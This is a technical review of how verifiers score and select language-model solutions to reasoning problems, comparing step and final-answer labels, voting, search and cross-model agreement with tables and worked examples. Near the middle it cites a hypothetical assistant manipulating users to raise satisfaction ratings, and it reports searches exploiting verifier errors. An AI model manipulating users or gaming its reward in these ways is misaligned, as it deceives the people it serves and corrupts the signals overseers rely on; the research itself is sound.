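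Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of labelling. In their controlled experiment, a verifier trained on a few solutions with step labels did about as well as one trained on many solutions with final-answer labels. DeepMind made roughly this comparison, between 1,560 step-labelled solutions and about 680,000 final answers. OpenAI had 48 times as many step-labelled solutions as DeepMind.

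This is plausible, but the amount of labelling wasn't the only difference. On GSM8K, faulty reasoning rarely reaches the right answer, so a final-answer label is nearly as good as a label for the whole solution. This means one of the two advantages of step labels found in the controlled experiment hardly exists there. DeepMind's process verifier also started from its outcome verifier, which would make the two verifiers' choices more alike. No one has varied these factors separately on GSM8K, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

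### Fourteen subjects in 2025: the lead disappears

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* tested whether the advantage of step labels extends beyond mathematics. The researchers trained outcome and process verifiers that output only scores, and a generative version of each.

They first trained all four verifiers on PRM800K and tested them on mathematics. The score-only process verifier beat the score-only outcome verifier, as OpenAI had found. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base, the score-only outcome verifier did worse than majority vote. Both generative verifiers beat the score-only ones, and the generative outcome verifier did slightly better than the generative process verifier.

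However, the outcome verifiers in this test didn't learn from final answers. The researchers counted a PRM800K solution as correct only if the human labellers had accepted every step, so both kinds of verifier relied on human step labels. The outcome verifiers also had few correct solutions to learn from. The test supports the idea that locating errors helps, but it provides little evidence on whether step labels are worth their cost.

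The main experiment used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, psychology, chemistry and history. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 training questions. The outcome verifiers learned from final answers, and the process verifiers from step labels by a larger Llama model that could see the reference answer. With 14-billion-parameter verifiers choosing among 16 solutions per test question, the results were:

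| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random solution | 50.3% |
| Majority vote | 57.2% |
| Score-only outcome verifier | 65.4% |
| Score-only process verifier | 65.6% |
| Generative outcome verifier | 70.0% |
| Generative process verifier | 64.3% |
| *Coverage* | 86.1% |

The two score-only verifiers tied, and the generative outcome verifier beat its process counterpart by almost six points. The overall pattern was the same for solutions from four other generators and for verifiers built on two other models. Retuning the process verifiers changed their scores by at most 1.5 points. The generative outcome verifier also came first on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. On medical and legal exams, it beat the generative process verifier with one generator and roughly tied with the other.

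### Is the number of steps to blame?

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* offers several explanations for the process verifiers' results, one of which is that errors accumulate over long solutions. If a verifier multiplies its step scores, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the scores' logarithms, so the errors in those logarithms add up too. If each step adds an independent error with variance σ², the total error after *T* steps has variance *T*σ². With σ = 0.1, the typical error in the logarithm is 0.2 after 4 steps and 0.5 after 25, so the product is typically off by a factor of 1.2 and 1.6, respectively. The paper proves that the variance still grows linearly with the number of steps even if errors in nearby steps partly cancel out.

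The corresponding theorem for outcome verifiers is less informative because it assumes that the variance of their error doesn't depend on the solution's length. Under that assumption, the error stays bounded however long the solution is. In practice, a long solution might well be harder for an outcome verifier to judge too.

The measurements support the explanation only for the generative process verifier. Both process verifiers became less accurate relative to the outcome verifiers as solutions got longer. Across the 14 subjects, the generative verifier's gain over majority vote was also smaller where solutions had more steps (a correlation of −0.61). For the score-only process verifier, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). That verifier ranked each solution by its lowest step score rather than the product of its step scores, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

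Another explanation is that process verifiers wrongly reject solutions that recover from a mistake. The researchers tested this on the 15.3% of *ProcessBench* solutions that have a wrong step but a right answer. The process verifiers did particularly badly, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones.

But the Qwen team had used these same 521 solutions to show the opposite failing, that many verifiers miss wrong steps when the final answer is right. Rejecting such a solution counts as an error in one test and as a success in the other. Some of the solutions may correct an earlier mistake, while others, like candidate C, reach the right answer by luck. Since the labels don't separate the two cases, the result shows that process verifiers are stricter, but not that they are mistaken.

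The same experiment provides better evidence about outcome verifiers. Replacing the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, while leaving the final step unchanged, sharply reduced the outcome verifiers' performance. Their scores therefore depended on the reasoning as well as the answer, which fits what Uesato and colleagues found on GSM8K.

### Is it the quality of the labels?

Label noise seems a more likely cause for the score-only process verifier, because it was so sensitive to random flips in PRM800K's labels. On MMLU-Pro, it was trained on a language model's judgements about law and medicine, while the outcome verifier's labels came from an answer key. The experiment therefore compares noisy step labels with nearly perfect final-answer labels, and a tie leaves open whether accurate step labels would be better.

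The generative process verifier tolerated random noise well in mathematics, so the researchers looked for a different cause. To produce its training examples, a model wrote checks of each solution, and the researchers kept a check only if its verdicts on the steps matched the labels. Most of the discarded checks were of long solutions, which offer more chances for a mismatch. The generative process verifier had about 94,000 examples, compared with 172,000 for the outcome version. The process verifier's examples were also roughly three steps shorter on average than the test solutions, and it did worst in the subjects where this gap was greatest.

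Two attempted fixes cast some doubt on this explanation. The researchers loosened the filter, which cut the mismatch by about a third, and separately relabelled the steps with a newer model. Neither change improved the verifier's accuracy. They trained all the verifiers with LoRA adapters and without reinforcement learning, so a different training method might change the ranking.

### Comparisons from 2026

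The newest results suggest that how a verifier uses its labels can matter more than the kind of label. Fan and colleagues trained several verifiers from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. ImplicitPRM, an existing method, learns step scores from final-answer labels, while SCAN uses cleaned-up rollout labels for each step. Their own method, TIPS, uses final-answer labels to reward a verifier that writes out its checks of the steps.

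| Verifier | Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted | none | 63.8 | 71.6% |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 final answers | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| SCAN | step labels from rollouts | 61.7 | 69.2% |
| TIPS | 3,200 final answers | 77.7 | 72.8% |

ImplicitPRM and SCAN both output only scores. SCAN, which was trained on step labels, was 20 points better at finding errors but only 0.4 points better at choosing answers. Step labels may therefore greatly improve a score-only verifier's error detection without making much difference to best-of-N.

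TIPS beats both with far fewer labels, so a verifier can learn to find errors without step labels if it already has some ability to check reasoning. TIPS also scores far higher than the verifier that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K's human labels, but that is weak evidence about the labels, because the Qwen team's verifier started from an older model and didn't write out its checks. A fair test would compare two generative verifiers trained by reinforcement learning, one on step labels and the other on final answers, but Fan and colleagues don't report such a test.

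Developers can also combine the two kinds of label. Gan and colleagues do this by applying final-answer labels only to the end of a solution, which avoids assuming that every step leading to a right answer is correct.

### Which labels to collect

When a program can check the answers and the verifier only has to choose among finished solutions, final-answer labels are the better starting point. The OpenAI experiments are the main evidence that step labels can still help in this setting, but they used 75,000 carefully labelled solutions to problems where faulty reasoning often leads to a right answer. Noisy automatic step labels gave no such advantage on MMLU-Pro.

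Step labels are more useful when the verifier has to locate an error or judge an unfinished solution. When Uesato and colleagues chose the best continuation after every step instead of ranking whole solutions, the share of wrong answers rose by about 1 percentage point with the process verifier and 3 points with the outcome verifier. TIPS may make step labels unnecessary for finding errors in mathematics, but its gains on agent tasks were smaller.

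*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* recommends score-only process verifiers for short solutions with clean labels, and outcome verifiers for long solutions or noisy labels. It recommends the generative outcome verifier when enough computation is available, but that verifier took more than 100 times as long per solution as the score-only ones.

Some tasks, such as writing a proof, have no answer that a program can check, so someone has to judge the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome labels where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step labels elsewhere. In teaching, for instance, the student needs to see correct steps as well as a right answer. Step labels require people who understand the task. A program can measure how much power a computer chip uses, but judging each decision in its design takes an expert.

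Mathematics is probably a favourable case for final-answer labels, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues describe a less favourable case, an assistant trained on how satisfied its users say they are. The assistant could raise its ratings by manipulating users, so outcome labels would train a verifier to score manipulation highly.

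## Choosing among many candidate solutions

A trained verifier scores each candidate, and developers can use the scores to produce one answer in several ways. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score. Other methods choose an answer by voting across the candidates, or use the scores to guide the generator as it produces a solution.

### Choosing from a finished pool

Suppose a generator writes ten solutions to the kennel problem, whose correct answer is 147 kg, and a verifier scores them like this:

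| Final answer | Number of samples | Verifier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 6 | 0.3 each |
| 147 | 3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.95 |

Majority vote returns 56. Best-of-10 returns 49, because the verifier overrates one wrong solution. A *weighted vote* adds up the scores behind each answer *a* and returns the answer with the highest total:

total(*a*) = Σ V(*x*, *y*ᵢ), summed over the samples *y*ᵢ that end in *a*.

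The totals are 2.1 for 147, 1.8 for 56 and 0.95 for 49, so the weighted vote correctly picks 147. A *top-k vote* gives one vote to each of the *k* highest-scoring samples. With *k* = 3, 147 wins by two votes to one. Setting *k* to 1 gives best-of-N, and setting it to the number of samples gives majority vote.

Voting makes it harder for one badly overrated solution to win. It also loses little when the verifier is poor, since a weighted vote with equal scores is just a majority vote. But it needs final answers that a program can compare, and it puts rare answers at a disadvantage even when they are correct. One MATH problem printed by Lightman and colleagues is to evaluate tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Their generator reached the right answer, −√3, about once in a thousand attempts, or roughly twice in 1,860 samples, and their process verifier ranked a correct solution first. In a weighted vote,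 two correct samples would give −√3 a total of at most 2, so a wrong answer shared by 300 samples would win with an average score of 0.01.

Lightman and colleagues tried weighted voting with this verifier and saw no noticeable gain over best-of-N. Weighted voting added 1.5 points on Yue and Qu's geometry problems, where the verifier was much weaker. These results fit the idea that voting mainly compensates for a poor verifier, though two cases are weak evidence.

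Cobbe and colleagues tested the top-k vote on GSM8K. With 100 samples, it worked best when only the top 3 to 5 samples voted. With 3,200 samples, the best number was about 30, a smaller share of the pool.

### What more samples do

Best-of-N accuracy in the same experiments rose as the number of samples per problem increased to 400, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 samples in most of their tests, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

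A verifier that rarely gets a single comparison wrong can still often select a wrong solution from many candidates. Suppose 2 of 100 samples are correct, and each of the 98 wrong ones independently has a 1% chance of outscoring the higher-scoring correct one. A correct solution ranks first only if none of the 98 outscores it, which has probability 0.99^98 ≈ 0.37, so the verifier returns a wrong solution about 63% of the time. In practice, wrong solutions often repeat the same mistake and get similar scores, so the chance of success would be somewhat higher than 37%.

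A larger pool also contains more correct solutions, and the best of them will score higher. Iyengar proves that as the number of samples grows, best-of-N accuracy on a problem approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores. Suppose that 45% of a generator's samples are correct and score 0.9, 5% are wrong and also score 0.9, 0.1% are wrong and score 0.99, and the rest are wrong and score low. Best-of-N then succeeds 45% of the time with one sample, 89% with 10, 81% with 100 and 33% with 1,000. Accuracy falls in the larger pools because a wrong solution that scores 0.99 is unlikely to appear among 10 samples but will probably appear among 1,000.

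The process verifier of Lightman and colleagues did not decline as samples were added, and its lead kept growing up to 1,860 samples. Extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth of the problems. Their outcome verifier got slightly worse with more samples on the easiest fifth.

Majority vote doesn't use a verifier, so verifier errors can't affect it, but its accuracy stops improving early. Once there are enough samples to show which answer the generator gives most often, further samples rarely change the result. On MATH problems, Iyengar reports that the accuracy of majority vote over solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose to 98%.

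### Sampling until the verifier accepts

A developer can also set a threshold for the verifier's score, sample solutions one at a time and return the first one that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that accuracy on a problem then can't exceed the share of accepted solutions that are correct, because rejecting earlier attempts doesn't make the next accepted one more reliable.

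Let *q* be that share and *s* the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample. Then the chance of returning a correct solution within *N* attempts is

*q* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

More attempts raise only the second factor. In the earlier example, the solve rate is 20%, the verifier's true positive and true negative rates are both 0.9, and *q* is 69%. The verifier accepts 26% of samples, so *s* is 0.26.

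| Attempts | Coverage | Correct solution returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% |

With a single attempt, using the verifier hurts performance, because it sometimes rejects a correct solution and there is no other to use. Iyengar found the same with real software-engineering agents. Filtering one attempt per task through a language-model verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

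Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the HumanEval benchmark's unit tests and used a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt, so these models couldn't match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote.

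They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. If a correct program is worth 1 and an accepted wrong one costs *c*, returning an accepted program pays off on average only when

*q* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

That requires *q* to be above 50% when *c* is 1 and above 80% when *c* is 4. Later attempts help less than earlier ones because problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The verifiers here were unit tests, so these numbers don't carry over to trained verifiers, but the ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong solution.

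### Searching through partial solutions

Process verifiers, and outcome verifiers that score every token, can also evaluate unfinished solutions. This lets a search algorithm drop bad partial solutions early and spend the computation on better ones.

In principle, choosing among candidates at every step can work much better than choosing among complete solutions. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, the generator gets each step right 80% of the time, and it never recovers from a wrong one. A complete solution is then correct with probability 0.8^10, or 11%, and at least one of four complete solutions is correct 37% of the time. If a perfect verifier instead picks the best of four candidates at every step, a step goes wrong only when all four are wrong, which has probability 0.2^4. For the same forty generated steps, the finished solution is then correct 98% of the time.

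Search is more vulnerable to verifier errors because it relies on the verifier ten times instead of once. If the verifier misses the correct candidates in 10% of its choices, search's success rate drops from 98% to 34%. At the same error rate, choosing once among four complete solutions succeeds 33% of the time, so search loses nearly all of its advantage.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared several kinds of search on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2 and a process verifier trained on rollouts. Their beam search with a budget of 16 and a width of 4 works as follows:

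1. The generator writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best 4.
3. The generator writes 4 continuations of each, which makes 16 again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the solutions are finished, and a weighted vote picks the answer.

In *lookahead search*, the generator continues every candidate for *k* more steps before each choice, and the verifier scores the result instead of the candidate itself. This should make the scores more accurate, but it multiplies the compute required by *k* + 1.

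Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst with the same amount of computation. Snell and colleagues think the searches were exploiting errors in the verifier. Some of the solutions the searches found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

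The results also depended on problem difficulty, which the researchers measured by the generator's solve rate. On the easiest two fifths of the problems, beam search got worse as the budget increased. It consistently beat best-of-N on the next two fifths, and no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal with two 7-billion-parameter generators. On GSM8K, with one finished solution each, search guided by a process verifier solved over 20 percentage points more of the problems than ordinary sampling. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search guided by an outcome verifier lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it used more computation, generating eight candidate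 steps for every solution it finished.

To find out why outcome-guided search failed, Yu and colleagues sampled rollouts from the partial solutions to see which could still reach the right answer. They attributed 77% to 89% of the failures to selection, meaning that the verifier discarded every good partial solution. In the rest, the generator had produced no good continuation at some step.

Unlike Snell and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that search fell furthest behind ordinary sampling on hard problems. But Yu and colleagues report coverage, while Snell and colleagues report the accuracy of the answer finally chosen. Ordinary sampling may well produce a few correct solutions to more of the hard problems, which a verifier then fails to pick out. Yu and colleagues show that search discards correct solutions, but they don't establish that ordinary sampling would give better final answers.

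Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) directly compared final answers in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process verifier with a Qwen generator of the same size on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, 8 samples | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8, ranked by the last step's score | 72.7% |
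| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| *Coverage, 8 samples* | 79.8% |

Monte Carlo tree search completes promising partial solutions, scores the results and uses the average scores to decide where to explore next. Greedy best-first search always extends the unfinished solution with the highest score, so it relies entirely on scores for unfinished solutions. No search method significantly beat best-of-8, and the searches generated considerably more text.

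Cinquin and colleagues think the verifier's scores for early steps are at fault. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that decline is unavoidable because much is still undecided early in a solution, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would predict the result less well. The methods that relied most on intermediate scores did worst, which is better evidence that the early scores are at fault.

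These results come from a few verifiers, none newer than early 2025, and a better verifier could change them. The process verifiers that Gan and colleagues trained in 2026 gained more in beam search than in best-of-N. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) still lists computation and reward model quality as the two main bottlenecks of tree search.

### Solving, revising or checking

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to generate new solutions, revise old ones or check answers more carefully. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a model to revise its own earlier answers. The revisions improved accuracy on average but turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the system needed a verifier or a vote to pick the best version from each series. Using all the computation on one long series of revisions worked best for easy problems, while a mix of revisions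 and fresh attempts worked better for harder ones.

Snell and colleagues roughly matched best-of-N with up to four times less computation by choosing the best method for each level of difficulty, for example using 16 samples instead of 64. They did not count the computation used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times their largest search budget. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with far fewer samples, and might sort the problems less accurately as a result.

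Each check a generative verifier writes uses computation that could generate another solution instead. Singhi and colleagues found that majority vote makes better use of a small compute budget. For larger budgets, they fitted a rule for dividing computation between solutions and checks. The number of solutions is proportional to *C*^0.57 and the number of checks per solution to *C*^0.39, where *C* is the computation available. With ten times as much computation, a developer would generate 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often.

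Iyengar tested whether such rules hold elsewhere, using eight language models prompted as judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts did not help on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges mostly repeated the mistake. On the GPQA science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

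Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried, including an adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' rule, scored at least 2.5 points below the best choice in hindsight in at least one setting. A plan chosen from measurements of the generator and verifier on a small set of labelled problems came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting. Stopping at the first accepted solution saved 5% to 25% of the budget on programming-contest problems without lowering accuracy.

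### Agreement among several models

Other models can help choose an answer without judging any solutions. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved each problem once without seeing the candidates. The method returns the candidate whose answer matches the largest number of these three models' answers, and breaks ties by how often each answer appears among the candidates.

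Liu compared this with four trained verifiers on the same candidates. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the 12 candidates | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen process verifier, 7 billion parameters | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen process verifier, 72 billion parameters | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
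| AceMath outcome verifier, 72 billion parameters | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM generative verifier, 14 billion parameters | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Agreement with the other models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| *Coverage* | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

Agreement came first or tied for first on every set, and its lead over all three process verifiers on MATH-500 is statistically significant. Its lead over AceMath on MATH-500 is only five problems out of 500, which could be chance. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so those results are less precise. On GPQA, the leads over the larger Qwen verifier and plain majority vote could also be chance.

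The comparison doesn't isolate checking ability either. When Qwen3-235B and the three other models answered the AIME 2024 problems themselves and took a majority vote, they got 70.0% right, while the candidate pool contained a correct answer for only 56.7%. They could therefore solve problems that the generator had failed twelve times. Some of the method's success comes from adding strong solvers, and a developer who has them might do better to return their answer directly.

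Liu attributes the advantage mainly to different models making different mistakes. Errors in repeated samples from one model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for models from different families. A panel of different models beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024 when the number of answers and the models' average accuracy were held equal. But the difference almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA, so the benefit of mixing models isn't reliable.

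Agreement also fails when the models share a mistake. Suppose each of *M* models independently solves a problem with probability *p*, and a model that fails gives the most common wrong answer with probability *s*. They all give that wrong answer with probability (1 − *p*)^*M* × *s*^*M*. For four models with *p* = 0.5, this is 0.4% when *s* is 0.5 and 4% when *s* is 0.9. On GPQA, the four models agreed on an answer marked wrong for 6 of 198 questions. Two of these were grading mistakes, and in one of the others, every model gave an energy per mole where the reference answer was per gram.

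Unanimity is still a useful sign that an answer is right in mathematics. The four models gave the same answer on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA they gave the same answer on only 13% of the questions, and 77% of those answers were right.

The method needs three full solutions from large models, whereas a score-only verifier needs one pass over each candidate. To generate fewer solutions, Liu first ran two models and used the other two only if the first two answers differed. This matched the accuracy of the full panel with an average of 2.2 solutions per MATH-500 problem and 3.2 per AIME 2024 problem. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. For programming tasks, Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs. When all four models' programs agreed, the chosen program passed the final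 tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when they didn't.

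## How verifier accuracy changes with the strength of generator and verifier

Three quantities matter when a verifier checks a generator's work: how often the generator solves the problems, how often the verifier's underlying model could solve them itself, and how accurately the verifier tells correct solutions from incorrect ones. A strong solver can be a poor verifier, and a verifier that catches most of one generator's mistakes may miss most of another's, so these quantities are not interchangeable, though papers often substitute one for another.

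### The size experiment on GSM8K

Cobbe and colleagues (2021) found that a large generator with a small verifier solved significantly more problems than a small generator with a large verifier. Verification worked well even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator, so they suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues.

Candidate B for the kennel problem, for example, never uses the numbers of dogs given in the problem. A verifier could learn to reject solutions that ignore given numbers without following any of the solutions' reasoning.

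The experiment can't confirm this, because the share of problems solved also depends on the generator's coverage. Suppose the large generator covers 90% of the problems and the small one covers 60%. If the small verifier picks a correct solution for 60% of the problems the large generator covers, that pair solves 54% of all problems. The small generator and large verifier would match that only if the verifier picked correctly on 90% of the problems the small generator covers. A stronger generator also puts more correct solutions into each pool, which makes picking one easier even for a bad verifier.

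Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, got the opposite result on the same problems. They fine-tuned small models on 12.3 million synthetic word problems, for which GPT-3.5 had written solutions in Python. They then trained outcome verifiers of three sizes and had each choose among 48 solutions per GSM8K problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| | 125M generator | 350M generator | 1.3B generator |
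|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no verifier | 63.1 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| 125M verifier | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| 350M verifier | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| 1.3B verifier | 76.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

The smallest generator with the largest verifier solved 76.1%, and the reverse pairing solved 71.7%. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, the figures were 74.1% and 72.2%. The researchers concluded that a developer with a limited number of parameters may do better to allocate them to the verifier. However, with the 350M verifier, moving from the smallest to the largest generator added 11.0 points, more than enlarging the verifier added with any generator.

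The two experiments probably disagree because a larger generator helped much more in OpenAI's experiment than in the other. OpenAI's generators were trained on 7,500 problems, and the largest did far better than the smaller ones. In the other experiment, which used much more training data, all of it synthetic, a generator ten times larger scored only 5 points higher with a single attempt. Enlarging a component helps most when that component is what limits the system's performance. Neither experiment measured whether a larger verifier judges a given solution more accurately.

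### Fifteen models as generators and verifiers

Zhou and colleagues measured all three quantities in September 2025, using GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For verifiers, they prompted general-purpose models to write out a check and give a verdict, without training any of them to verify.

Each of the fifteen models wrote 64 solutions to every problem in 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions from the multi-subject set MMLU-Pro and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. A model's solving ability was measured by the share of its solutions that were correct, and a problem's easiness by the average share of correct solutions to it across all models. Each model then judged eight solutions by every generator to each problem, half of them correct where possible.

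The true positive rate, the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts, rose steadily as problems got easier. The true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions it rejects, showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which helps to explain the first result. If a verifier works through the kennel problem and leaves out three of the dogs, it gets 56 and rejects candidate A, which is correct. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for such mistakes in a sample of GPT-4o's checks. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, which leaves about three fifths to other causes.

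The generator's strength mainly affected the true negative rate. To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured this rate only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other verifiers showed the same decline in all three subject areas. The true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly with stronger generators, approaching 1. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be only (1 + 0.17)/2 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

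Weak generators tend to make errors that are easy to spot. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers, and found fewer of these errors in solutions from stronger generators. A strong generator more often overlooks a case early and then reasons consistently from that mistake. Candidate B is a simple example, because all its calculations are correct.

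Wrong reference answers may add to the decline. When the reference answer is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as a mistake, and a verifier that accepts it is also counted as wrong. But this can't explain much of a fall from 0.68 to 0.17. For it to explain the whole fall, three quarters of the stronger generator's "wrong" solutions would have to be correct, assuming the verifier still rejected 68% of the truly wrong solutions and accepted all the mislabelled ones.

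### Solving ability and verifying ability

Across all problems, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Within groups of similar difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found different shapes:

| Average solve rate of the problems | How balanced accuracy changed with the verifier's solving ability |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics, flat in the other subjects |
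| 40–50% (medium) | Rose in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rose in a straight line until the verifier solved about 90% of the problems, then much more steeply |

On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but as verifiers both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. The researchers think a verifier needs to solve most problems of a given kind before extra solving ability makes it more reliable, and none of their models had reached that level on the hard problems.

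The easiest problems give the clearest evidence that solving and verifying are separate abilities. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. A verifier that can solve a problem on its own should be able to reject a wrong answer to it, so when it accepts one, the reasoning in the solution presumably led it to the wrong verdict.

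On hard questions with few answer options, verifiers did worse than guessing. This can happen when a verifier accepts only solutions that match its own answer. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution. It also rejects only half of the wrong solutions, assuming they are spread evenly over the two wrong options, so its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. With ten options and the same even spread, it would reject eight ninths of the wrong solutions, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.44. Such a verifier can therefore score much lower on a three-option test than on an open-ended one.

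Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which write extended reasoning before a verdict. Both still rejected fewer wrong solutions as the generators got stronger, but the drop was smaller than without the extended reasoning. Unlike the other verifiers, they were better at rejecting wrong solutions when the problems were easier. The main trends also held for the much larger Qwen3-235B and with different prompts.

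*Hard2Verify* found a similar pattern when 2025 frontier models judged each other's steps on olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified Claude's errors more easily than those of the other two models. Claude was the weakest of the three, and as a verifier it marked nearly every step as correct and couldn't identify the stronger models' errors. In contrast to Zhou and colleagues' result, Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, so a stronger generator's correct work may also be harder to recognise on very hard problems.

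When a model checks its own solutions, improving the model changes all three quantities at once. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verification accuracy generally rises with solving ability, but stronger models gain less from checking their own work. The mistakes a stronger model still makes are ones it is less likely to notice.

### One verifier and two generators

A calculation shows how much the falling true negative rate matters. Take the two rates measured for Qwen2.5-72B, and assume that it accepts 90% of correct solutions from both generators. Assume also that the weaker generator solves 40% of the problems and the stronger one 80%. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is then

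0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.32) = 0.65 for the weaker generator, and

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.83) = 0.81 for the stronger one.

Out of 1,000 solutions by each generator:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 400 | 800 |
| True negative rate | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 360 | 720 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 192 | 166 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 65% | 81% |
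| Gain over the solve rate | 25 points | 1 point |

The verifier rejects 114 of the stronger generator's solutions, and 80 of those are correct, so using it as a filter would discard more correct solutions than incorrect ones.

The gain shrinks for two reasons. First, a generator that is already right 80% of the time leaves less room for improvement. If the true negative rate had stayed at 0.68, 92% of the accepted solutions would be correct, a gain of 12 points instead of 25. Second, the true negative rate is lower, which reduces the gain from 12 points to 1. The smaller room for improvement therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the total fall.

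Filtering raises accuracy only if the verifier accepts a larger share of the correct solutions than of the wrong ones. Here it accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 83% of the wrong ones. If the true positive rate were 80% instead of 90%, filtering would lower accuracy slightly, to 79%, and even a rate of 100% would raise it only to 83%. The exact numbers also assume that the measured rates hold on other problems, since the rates were measured only on problems that every generator sometimes failed.

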